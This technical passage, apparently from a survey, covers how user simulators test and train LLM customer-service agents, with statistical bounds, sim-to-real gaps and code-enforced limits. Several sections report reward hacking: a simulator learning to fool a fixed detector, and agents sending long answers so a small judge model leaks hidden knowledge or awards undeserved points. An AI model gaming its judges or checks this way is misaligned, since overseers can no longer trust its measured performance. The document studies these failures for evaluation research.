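| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

In the table, a prompted assistant conveys most of the information but is easy to recognise as a simulator, while the older fine-tuned models sound more natural but leave out more of what they were supposed to say. Training for either quality alone can make the other worse, because a simulator could convey everything by reciting its instructions in the first message, or sound natural while chatting about something else.

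Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned UserLM-2.0 on real messages, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or slips into the assistant's role, and a score of 0 cancels the rest of the reward. Coverage is the share of the required information that the simulated user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the conversation as real and 0 otherwise. Termination rewards the simulated user for ending the conversation once it has said everything and penalises it for leaving early.

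The detector needed regular retraining. When the researchers left it unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. The finished model fooled at least one of the three test detectors in only 11.3% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for a model trained with no reward for naturalness. Replacing the detector with an LLM judge also gave poor results. This casts some doubt on Mehri and colleagues' finding that their simulators stayed about as natural while getting better at following goals, because an LLM judge rated their naturalness.

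UserLM-2.0 is a considerable advance, but most of the improvement comes from staying on task. The strictest of the three detectors, which was trained separately to recognise each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model easier for this detector to recognise, even though the model fooled at least one of the other detectors slightly more often.

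UserLM-2.0 still does poorly with complicated requests. When the user had one piece of information to convey, 91% of its conversations were valid. With seven pieces, 13% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real users' conversations. Marta's scenario has several pieces: her name, her booking number, when she booked, the refund she wants, and her wish to keep the room if she can't get one. UserLM-2.0 was also trained on chatbot conversations without tools or databases, and Gul and colleagues did not test it with an agent that can cancel a booking.

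## What does a pass in simulation guarantee?

Two of the systems described so far come with a guarantee. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a developer could release an agent built with Machines Talking To Machines, their method of generating training dialogues from two bots, "with a guaranteed minimum task completion rate". Sierra promises on its Ghostwriter page to "Guarantee agent quality at every stage of development".

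Neither guarantee includes a number. The 2018 paper doesn't give the minimum rate or test whether an agent completes anyone's task. Shah and colleagues also write that their method "hinges on" a user model reasonably close to actual users, but they don't measure how close theirs is. Sierra makes its promise above a description of automatically generated simulations, and the page doesn't define quality.

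A pass in simulation can support a guarantee with a number in it, but the number covers less than either phrase suggests.

### One agent, one simulator, fresh conversations

The easiest case is an agent that has stopped changing. Suppose the hotel's developer finishes the agent, generates 300 new scenarios, runs each one once, and sees no failures. If the agent fails each conversation with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a clean run of n conversations is

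(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 conversations without a failure only 4.9% of the time. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A developer who always uses this method will set the bound below the true failure rate at most one time in twenty. If the agent had failed three of the 300 conversations, the bound would be about 2.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, which is practical with a simulator but rarely with people.

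The conversations must be independent, though. If the developer runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent either always passes a scenario or always fails it, the 300 conversations give no more information than ten would, and the bound is 26%. The developer can learn whether the agent is consistent by repeating a scenario, but has to add scenarios to learn how it does on untried ones.

The 1% upper bound on the share of failed conversations also applies only to this version of the agent, tested with this acceptance check, this simulator, and scenarios from this generator. It no longer applies if the developer switches to a different LLM to play the guests. It also doesn't cover mistakes in the check itself, such as the one about Sofia's refund.

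### Picking the best of twenty versions

A development loop produces and tests many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score, which makes that score misleading even if every test is fair.

Imagine 20 versions that are all equally good and would each pass 80% of all possible simulated conversations. The developer tests each on its own 100 conversations. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

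√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or four points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, which puts it near 87%. The developer releases the winner expecting 87% and gets 80%, with the same simulated users as before.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. The disappointment comes from the selection, because a version that was lucky in its test is more likely to be chosen. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three options with a true value of zero appears to be worth 0.85 standard deviations more. The effect grows slowly with the number of options. With 100 versions instead of 20, the hotel's winner would score about 90%.

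The expected disappointment is smaller when the versions' true scores are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction kept this finding, though it replaced some of the paper's figures. More testing also reduces the disappointment. With 10,000 conversations per version, the winner's score in the hotel example would be less than one point too high.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new scenarios and report only the second score. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the first score instead, using Bayesian methods, which combine a measurement with what one believed beforehand. In the simplest case, the adjusted score is

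m + v / (v + e) × (x − m)

where x is the winner's score, m is the average true pass rate the developer expects among versions, v is how much the true rates vary (as a variance), and e is the variance due to chance. If the developer expects true rates to vary around 80% with a standard deviation of four points, v and e are equal, and the adjusted score is 83.5%. If all the versions are really the same, v is zero and the adjusted score is 80%. The method depends on a good guess for v, whereas a second test doesn't.

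Selection also weakens the bound from a clean run. To allow for 20 versions, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. A winner with no failures in 300 conversations then has an upper bound of about 2% on its failure rate, instead of 1%. The increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the developer wrote all 20 versions before seeing any results, which isn't true in a closed loop, where the results of one test shape the next version.

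### Using the same scenarios again and again

Keeping the test scenarios fixed makes versions of the agent comparable. But because the scenarios don't change, the test becomes a worse measure of quality each time its results are used to revise the agent.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used pure noise to demonstrate the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no program could predict the labels of new records with more than 50% accuracy. They built a predictor using half of the records and held back the other half to check it.

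An analyst then looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the first half and kept those that showed the same relationship in the second half. With 10,000 attributes, many pass both checks by coincidence. A predictor that combined the 500 strongest of these scored over 63% on both halves, but about 50% on new data.

A loop can make the same mistake with a prompt. It adds sentences one at a time, keeps each one that makes more of the frozen scenarios pass, and then reports the score on those same scenarios. Some of the sentences handle a whole class of guests, while others only happened to help with four or five particular guests.

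One of the methods that Dwork and colleagues use to limit the damage is to count the agents that the loop could have produced. If the loop learns only k yes-or-no answers from the test, it can end with at most 2ᵏ different agents. For an agent that passes all n scenarios, the 95% bound on the failure rate is then the p that solves

2ᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 scenarios and 20 yes-or-no answers to "is this version better?", the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 5.5%. But optimisers such as GEPA get much more information than that, because an LLM reads the transcripts of failed conversations. A thousand bits, enough to store about 125 characters of plain text, raise the bound to 90%. A clean run, taken alone, is then almost no evidence about new scenarios. The agent may still fail far less than 90% of the time, and the optimiser may not have memorised anything.

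Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to the held-back data. For each question, it compares the score on the working data with the score on the held-back data. If the two are close, within about four points in their experiment, it returns only the working score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-back data. If they are further apart, it returns the held-back score with some random noise, and it stops answering once it has done this a set number of times. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

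However, the theorem behind it requires about 6.9 million held-back records to keep every answer within ten points of the truth for 100 questions, with a budget of five and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their own experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

Reuse is easier to deal with when the developer has a simulator. New data is scarce in most of machine learning, but a scenario generator can produce another 300 scenarios at any time. The loop can reuse its working scenarios without limit, provided that the final score comes from new scenarios generated after the loop has finished. This removes the problem of reuse completely, but only for the kinds of scenarios the generator produces. If it never produces a guest who booked through a travel website, none of the new sets will include one.

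### From simulated users to people

Everything so far concerns simulated users. To apply a result to real users, the developer needs to know how much their conversations with the agent differ from simulated ones.

Let P be the probability distribution of the agent's conversations with simulated users, and Q the distribution of its conversations with real ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of conversations A:

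TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible conversations x. The conversations that pass the acceptance check are one such set. Therefore

|success with simulated users − success with real users| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance is easiest to see for a single reply. Suppose the agent asks guests when they booked. Of the simulated guests, 70% say "yesterday" and 30% give the exact time. Of the real guests, 65% say "yesterday", 30% give the exact time, and 5% say they have no idea. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, or (5% + 0% + 5%) / 2 = 5%.

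Small differences build up over a conversation. Suppose that simulated and real users differ by at most δ at every turn, given the same conversation up to that point. Now pair the two kinds of conversation so that they match as often as possible. With δ = 5%, at least 95% match after the first user turn. The agent can't tell matching conversations apart, so it behaves the same way in both, as do its tools. After the second turn, at least 95% of those still match, and so on. After T turns, the share that no longer matches is at most

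1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

For ten turns this is 40%. An agent that passes 90% of simulated conversations could therefore pass only 50% with real users. The limits for other cases, in percentage points, are:

| Difference per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| 5% | 23 | 40 | 64 |
| 20% | 67 | 89 | 99 |

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The lemma limits how wrong a prediction of total reward can be when the learner's model of the world is slightly wrong. In its usual form, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the error is at most

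ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward and ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next state, counted as twice the total variation distance. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, so that about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, errors about the next state count in proportion to the square of that number of steps, while errors about the reward matter less. The survey adds that this is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

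*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the lemma's usual bound is much too pessimistic for long tasks. With a 5% difference per step and γ = 0.99, it allows an error of 495 in a total reward that can't exceed 100. The usual proof counts the model as going wrong on another 5% of all cases at each step, even after it has gone wrong on every case. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share of cases in which the model is still right, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This is the same calculation as the pairing of conversations above, and it reduces the limit on the error from 495 to 83.

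They also proved that nobody can improve on their bound without knowing more about the errors, by constructing two worlds that differ by exactly the bound. The hotel's simulated and real guests could be such a pair. Suppose that at every turn 5% of the real guests ask for a human, simulated guests never do, and the agent always fails once someone asks. The agent would then pass 100% of the simulated conversations and about 60% of the real ten-turn conversations.

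The limit is even weaker for comparing agents. Lobel and Parr show that the agent that does best in the simulator can fall short of the best possible agent by up to twice the limit for a single agent. If a ten-turn simulation can be off by 40 points for each of two versions, one version is guaranteed to be better for real users only if it leads by more than 80 points in simulation.

In practice the bound is usually too loose to use. It assumes that whenever two conversations differ, one succeeds and the other fails, but most differences between users are harmless. If a person types "Daiki Johnson 80273" and a simulator puts the same facts in a polite sentence, the agent may handle both correctly. By a strict count, though, the two users differ at nearly every turn, so the bound is close to 100 points. The gaps that researchers have measured between simulators and people are much smaller,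 at around 14 points for the most lenient simulators in the largest comparison.

The developer could count two messages as the same if they mean the same thing. This makes δ smaller, but the bound then holds only if wording never affects the agent, which the developer would have to show separately.

The value of δ is also unknown. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, note that methods for moving from simulation to reality assume a known limit on the simulator's error. Tests of realism can't supply that limit, because they can show that a difference exists but not that all differences are small. In the blind test in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the rates at which annotators judged simulated and real customers to be human differed by only 0.4 percentage points. If the sample is accurate, this means the total variation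 distance is at least 0.4 percentage points, but it could still be as large as 90.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether measures of realism can detect bad simulators. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, documents and other products, and had a simulated user replay each one. They then damaged the simulator in ten ways, such as making it approve broken work, stop too early, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. They checked whether four existing sets of measures scored the damaged versions lower than the undamaged one.

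The sets adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and the one from VISTA detected five. The measures from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the study that ranked 31 simulators, detected none. None of these four sets detected the simulator that favoured one agent, although the bias changed the agents' scores and ranking. A good realism score is therefore no substitute for δ. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because they also designed the faults.

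The developer can still use the formula to plan a test. At 5% per turn, simulating three turns instead of ten reduces the limit from 40 points to 14. The hotel could start each simulation partway through a real conversation, just after a guest has asked for a refund, and simulate only the turns that follow.

### Correcting the simulator with a few people

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is on hard tasks and better on moderate ones, so subtracting a fixed safety margin from the simulated score won't work. The developer has to measure the error for their own agent by testing it with people, though fewer than they would need without a simulator.

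Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for scientists who have many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model and a few expensive measurements. Here the simulated result is the prediction and the result with a person is the measurement. The developer runs N scenarios with the simulator only. A further n scenarios, chosen at random, are run both ways. If f is the simulated result of a scenario and Y is the result with a person, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the estimated success rate with people is

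average of f over the N scenarios − average of (f − Y) over the n scenarios

The second part, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates how much the simulator overstates the agent's success.

Suppose the hotel's agent passes 90% of 2,000 simulated scenarios. The developer runs another 100 both ways, with these results:

| | Passes with a person | Fails with a person |
|---|---|---|
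| Passes with the simulator | 73 | 15 |
| Fails with the simulator | 1 | 11 |

In these 100 scenarios, the agent passes 88 with the simulator and 74 with people, so the simulator is 14 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 90% − 14 = 76%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_(f−Y) / n + σ²_f / N)

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the differences and σ²_f is the variance of the simulated results. The three ways of using the data compare as follows:

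| Data used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated conversations | 90% | 88.7% to 91.3% |
| 100 conversations with people | 74% | 65.4% to 82.6% |
| Both | 76% | 68.5% to 83.5% |

The simulator alone gives a precise answer, but its error is much larger than its interval would indicate. Combining the simulated and human data gives an interval about as narrow as 133 conversations with people would, so the developer needs a quarter fewer of those conversations. Even an unlimited number of simulations would only shrink the interval from 7.5 to 7.3 points on each side, because the remaining uncertainty is about the simulator's error, which only the 100 paired scenarios measure.

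The saving depends on whether the agent fails in the same scenarios with the simulator as with people, and matching the overall rate isn't enough. Suppose the agent again passes 88 scenarios with the simulator and 74 with people, but 18 pass only with the simulator and four only with people. The combined interval is then 8.9 points on each side, slightly wider than the 8.6 points from people alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

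Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found the same pattern with a real robot arm and a simulated copy. They tested it on picking up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. For one control program, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they limited the second program to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and there was no reduction.

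They improved the match by running each simulated trial from 20 slightly different positions and averaging the results. The hotel's developer could similarly run each paired scenario 20 times with the simulator and use the share of passes as f. The saving of 20 to 25% is modest and comes from work on robots. The developer would first have to use the paired scenarios to measure the correlation for a customer-service agent.

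The method makes no assumption about how good the simulator is, and this is its great advantage over the total variation bound. It does make other assumptions:

- The paired scenarios and the simulated ones must come from the same population. If the developer gives the easy scenarios to people and the hard ones to the simulator, the correction is wrong.
- The simulator must be independent of the paired data. A developer who adjusts it until it matches those 100 people needs another 100 to measure the remaining error.
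- The agent must stay the same. The 14 points describe how one version does with one simulator, and the next version may have a different gap.
- The interval formula assumes fairly large samples. Badithela and colleagues used a more cautious calculation that also holds for small ones.

The result also applies only to the kind of people who took part. Paid participants playing Marta don't have their own money at stake, as real guests do. The developer could instead pick 100 real conversations at random and write a matching scenario for each, but the transcript then influences the simulated guest. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced this fault by turning a user's dissatisfaction with the original agent into a permanent trait. The simulated user kept complaining even when a new agent did everything right.

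Even a good correction to a simulator goes out of date. Parikh and colleagues, at Amazon, studied operators who fit a simulator to past data and then keep updating it with data from daily business. Those data cover only the outcomes of actions the operator took. A shop that sells out learns that customers wanted everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more. Similarly, a hotel whose agent never offers a date change to guests who cancel late will not learn from its own records that guests have started to want one.

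In their simulation of a fleet of vending machines, updating the stocking plan from daily data was often enough when demand changed at only a few machines. When it changed at many, trying other stock levels on a random sample of machines usually did better. If stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy gained more than a few percent over keeping the original plan. For the hotel, this suggests repeating the paired test periodically and, if a mistake would be expensive, occasionally trying a different response on a small random share of guests.

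### Limits that hold for every user

The guarantees above apply to averages, so they can't rule out a single late refund to an unusually persuasive guest. To prevent one, the developer has to make late refunds impossible.

The hotel's refund tool can apply the rule itself:

pay only if (current time − booking time) ≤ 24 hours

If Marta talks the agent into a refund after thirty hours, the agent calls the tool and the tool rejects the request. The probability of a late refund through this tool is zero with both simulated and real guests, however much they differ. It stays zero regardless of how the agent was trained, whether a new version is worse, or whether guests change next year. The developer can test the code at 23 hours 59 minutes and at 24 hours 1 minute instead of running thousands of conversations.

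This works only if the tool reads the booking time from the database and is the only way to pay. If the agent supplies the time, the tool may accept Marta's "yesterday". If the agent can also issue vouchers or edit bookings, it might give the money away another way, such as by changing the booking date first. Putting a rule in code also doesn't correct a misreading of it. For example, if the database replaces the booking time when a guest moves her stay, Sofia gets a refund she isn't due.

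Code can also limit the damage when no exact rule exists. Suppose the hotel lets the agent decide when to make goodwill payments, but the tool stops at 500 euros a day until an employee approves more. The agent may still spend the money badly, but the hotel can't lose more than 500 euros a day this way without that approval. The tool can also enforce the rule that guests must agree before a cancellation by requiring the guest to press a button, rather than relying on the agent's report that the guest said yes.

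These limits only prevent actions, so they can't make the agent useful. A tool that rejects every request never pays a late refund, but it also denies Ali the refund he is entitled to. Judges and people still have to check what the agent tells guests. A sensible division is for the tools to enforce the rules whose violation would cause serious harm, and for simulation and human tests to cover everything else.

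### What each claim needs

By this standard, the 2018 guarantee lacks a stated rate and a test with people, and Sierra's doesn't define what it covers. A limit enforced in code comes closest to a guarantee in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't depend on the simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also conclude that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, not that it can handle people.

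| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| This version fails at most 1% of simulated conversations | No failures in 300 new, independent scenarios, with the agent unchanged | Results with another simulator or with people; whether the check is right |
| The best of 20 versions passes 87% in simulation | A second test of the winner on new scenarios | The same |
| The new version is better for people than the old one | Tests of both versions with people, or a simulated lead of more than twice a known limit on the simulator's error | Whether every group of users benefits |
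| The agent succeeds with at least 68% of people | A random sample of scenarios run with people, alone or combined with simulation | Results with customers unlike the participants, after a change to the agent, or after customers change |
| The agent never pays a late refund | A check in the only tool that can pay, using the database's own booking time | Whether the rule is right; whether guests who qualify get their money |
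| "Guaranteed minimum task completion rate" (Shah and colleagues) | A stated rate and a test with people from the intended population | The rate itself, since the paper measures no completed tasks |
| "Guarantee agent quality" (Sierra) | A definition of quality, with a limit in code or a test with people for each part of it | All of it, until Sierra says what quality includes |

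## How does an agent come to fit the simulator instead of the user?

A development loop keeps the changes that raise the agent's score with simulated users, so the score nearly always goes up. Some of the increase may be worth nothing to people. Let S be the agent's success rate with the simulator and H its success rate with people. The sim-to-real gap is then G = S − H, and when a new version replaces an old one, the change in the simulated score has two parts:

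ΔS = ΔH + ΔG

Here ΔH is the real gain and ΔG is the gain specific to the simulator. A constant gap between simulated and real scores does little harm when a developer compares versions. If simulated scores are always 14 points too high, a five-point gain in simulation is still a five-point gain with people. Overfitting to the simulator widens the gap. Unlike the lucky score of the best of twenty versions, the simulator-specific gain doesn't disappear on new scenarios, because the same simulator plays the users in those too.

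The loop measures only ΔS, so it can't separate the two parts. Suppose the hotel's loop can make four edits to the agent's prompt and makes them in order of how much each raises the simulated score. The numbers are invented.

| Edit | Real gain | Gain specific to the simulator | Simulated score | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | | | 60% | 55% |
| Look up the booking time before discussing a refund | +12 | 0 | 72% | 67% |
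| Offer late guests a cancellation without a refund | +6 | +1 | 79% | 73% |
| Ask for name, booking number and reason in one numbered list | −1 | +5 | 83% | 72% |
| End each reply by asking the guest to confirm that everything is settled | −2 | +5 | 86% | 70% |

Simulated guests fill in the whole list and readily confirm that everything is settled, but real guests answer one item out of three and find the closing question tiresome. The simulated score rises by 26 points, of which 15 reflect real improvement, and the agent works best for people after two edits. Edits that fix real faults tend to bring large gains but soon run out. Edits that fit the simulator's quirks can keep adding small gains long afterwards, and the simulated score doesn't show when the gains stop coming from real fixes.

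The simulator can also become less accurate as the agent changes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the sim-to-real gap that resembles the simulation lemma. The limit averages the simulator's error at each turn over the agent's conversations with real users, so each new version of the agent has its own set of simulator errors. A simulator might imitate guests well when the agent asks one plain question and badly when it sends a numbered list. Optimising for a high simulated score then favours the version of the agent whose score the simulator inflates.

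### Missing behaviour, hints and the judge's taste

The simplest cause is that the simulator lacks some behaviour that real users have. The agent gets no practice with that behaviour, and an edit that makes the agent worse at handling it isn't penalised. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from restaurant search, where real users sometimes ask whether there is anything else on offer. Simulators with hand-written rules had a rule for this request, but simulators that had learned from recordings did not, so agents trained with the learned simulators met it less often. Those agents generally did worse with people, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the simulators leaving some possible paths unexplored.

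An agent can also learn wording that draws hints or approval from the simulator, because the simulator usually has information that the agent needs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents helped a simulated user edit a document or solve a math problem, and the simulated user had the correct result in its prompt. Simulators that relied only on a prompt tended to accept faulty work or give the answer away too early. Training with such a simulator lowered the agent's document score, which measures how closely the final text matches the target, from 32.2 to 26.1. It also increased the agent's output from about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4,000. Training with a simulator that had first learned from example conversations raised the score to 34.6.

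In mathematics, though, both simulators raised accuracy, from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted one and to 91.5% with the other. A leaky simulator therefore doesn't hurt performance on every task. This work used a larger LLM in place of people throughout, so the damage in document editing was itself measured with another simulator.

Undeserved approval can be hard to spot in a transcript. In one of the faults that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced, the simulated user excused a chosen agent's errors, accepted imperfect work and gave warmer feedback, but kept its goal, requirements and style. Its messages stayed polite and on topic but no longer reflected the quality of the work. The researchers wrote this leniency into the prompt, but an agent in a loop could find phrasing that makes the simulated user lenient.

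Finally, an agent can learn to exploit mistakes made by the model that judges it. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) describes a task in which the agent has to uncover hidden knowledge. During training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, both played the user and awarded the points. Agents learned to send long answers repeatedly, which caused the model to reveal the hidden knowledge or award points for answers that did not meet the criteria. An existing training method, UserRL, produced longer answers and higher training scores than the paper's own method, but lower scores when GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B as user and judge.

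Judges that score simulators can be exploited in the same way. Gul and colleagues found that their simulator learned to evade a fixed detector. A database check leaves the agent no judge to exploit, but it can't add user behaviour that the simulator lacks, and it will pass an agent that reached the right result using a hint no customer would give.

### Early evidence from restaurant search

Dialogue system researchers saw the problem long before LLMs. In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues proposed training an agent with one simulator and testing it with another. They found that a strategy learned with a good simulator still worked with poor ones.

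In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues used this test to compare a rule-based, agenda-based simulator with a neural network trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues. They trained five agents on each simulator for 4,000 dialogues and tested every agent on both. The table gives average success rates.

| Agents trained with | Tested with the rule-based simulator | Tested with the learned simulator |
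|---|---|---|
| Rule-based simulator | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Learned simulator | 94.0% | 96.6% |

An agent could be almost perfect with the rule-based simulator and fail more than half the time with the learned one. The learned simulator looks much better for training, but agents overfitted to it too. After 1,000 dialogues, agents trained with it succeeded 95.4% of the time with the learned simulator and 97.3% with the rule-based one. After 4,000, their success rate had risen to 96.6% with the learned simulator but fallen to 94.0% with the rule-based one. Kreyssig and colleagues saw this fall in all five agents and suggest that the agents had learned to exploit the learned simulator's shortcomings.

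People then talked to four of the agents, in 250 dialogues each. As judged by the users, the two agents trained with the learned simulator succeeded 91.8% and 93.4% of the time, and the two trained with the rule-based simulator succeeded 90.0% and 88.5% of the time. The ranking matches the simulated tests, but the differences were only a few points, compared with a 54-point drop in simulation. The human test was easier than the simulated ones because every goal was achievable. Even so, the 45.5% measured in simulation would have been a very poor forecast of success with real users.

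For each training simulator, the agent that had done best on the *other* simulator did better with people. These differences are under two points, well within chance for 250 dialogues, but Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger comparison. They built six simulators, three with hand-written rules and three learned from data, and trained an agent with each. Every agent then held 200 dialogues with every simulator. About 100 people also tried each agent and reported whether it had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half a point.

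| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average over all six simulators | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, sentences retrieved from recordings | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, template sentences | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, sentences retrieved from recordings | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
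| Learned, one network for everything | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The agent with the best score on its own simulator, 99.0%, came fifth with people, and the agent that came first with people was fifth on its own simulator. The rank correlation with results from people is −0.09 for agents' scores on their own simulators and 0.83 for their average scores over all six simulators. Six agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

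Learned simulators trained the better agents in Kreyssig and colleagues' experiment but mostly the worse ones in Shi and colleagues'. Learning from real dialogues therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulator will train better agents. The result also depends on what the simulator learned to do and what it left out.

### One training recipe, four simulators

Neither study involved LLMs, and their simulators differed in many ways at once. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent experiment. They trained copies of the same assistant with the same algorithm and judges, and changed only the simulated user.

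All four simulators came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three were role-players, which follow a prompt telling them to act as a user:

- The plain role-player writes every message itself.
- The second takes its opening message from a real conversation and writes the rest.
- The third also gets a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

The researchers made the fourth simulator by fine-tuning the model on users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned a fifth on later conversations with different assistants and used it only for testing.

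The assistant began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. It held roughly 100,000 simulated conversations per training run, each with at most five messages from the user. Two LLM judges scored each conversation for helpfulness. The judges could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it. The table shows the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with a column for each assistant and a row for each test simulator.

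| Tested with | Before training | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with role-player, real opening | Trained with role-player, real opening and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, real opening and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
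| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because some simulated users are easier to help than others. Within each row, only the assistant changes. The assistant that trained with the plain role-player gained 20 points with it but only 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. The assistant that trained with a fine-tuned simulator gained between 20 and 24 points in every row, including the four for simulators it hadn't trained with. With the plain role-player, it scored 0.2 points higher than the assistant that had trained with that role-player.

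The differences grew during a conversation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, later messages were harder to answer well. Scores fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-player than for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When a role-player played the user, scores stayed about level from turn to turn.

The researchers then tested three of the assistants with 283 people. Each participant chose something to write, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and worked on it with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. With ties counted as half, the results were:

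| Comparison | Preference for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

A 20-point gain in simulation produced no detectable gain with people. Participants liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player, but often found its writing stiff and too reliant on bullet points. They described the other trained assistant as more personal and more attentive to context, but sometimes too long or too literary. A 58% preference is a modest but real improvement, and it came from changing only the simulated user in training.

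Training with role-players looked more useful when Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a larger set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant has to write the next reply. Three LLMs not used in training checked the replies against a list of requirements for each conversation. Assistants trained with the three role-players beat the untrained one 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.3% of the time, from the least realistic role-player to the most. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it 68.4% of the time. Real openings and personas therefore helped, but they closed only part of the gap with the fine-tuned simulator. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

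### A bigger simulator isn't always a better one

When a model plays the user poorly, a natural response is to replace it with a stronger model. Suh and colleagues also tried this, and again compared the resulting assistants with the untrained one on WildBench.

| Simulator | Model behind it | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player with personas | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 61.3% |
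| Role-player with personas | Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75.0% |

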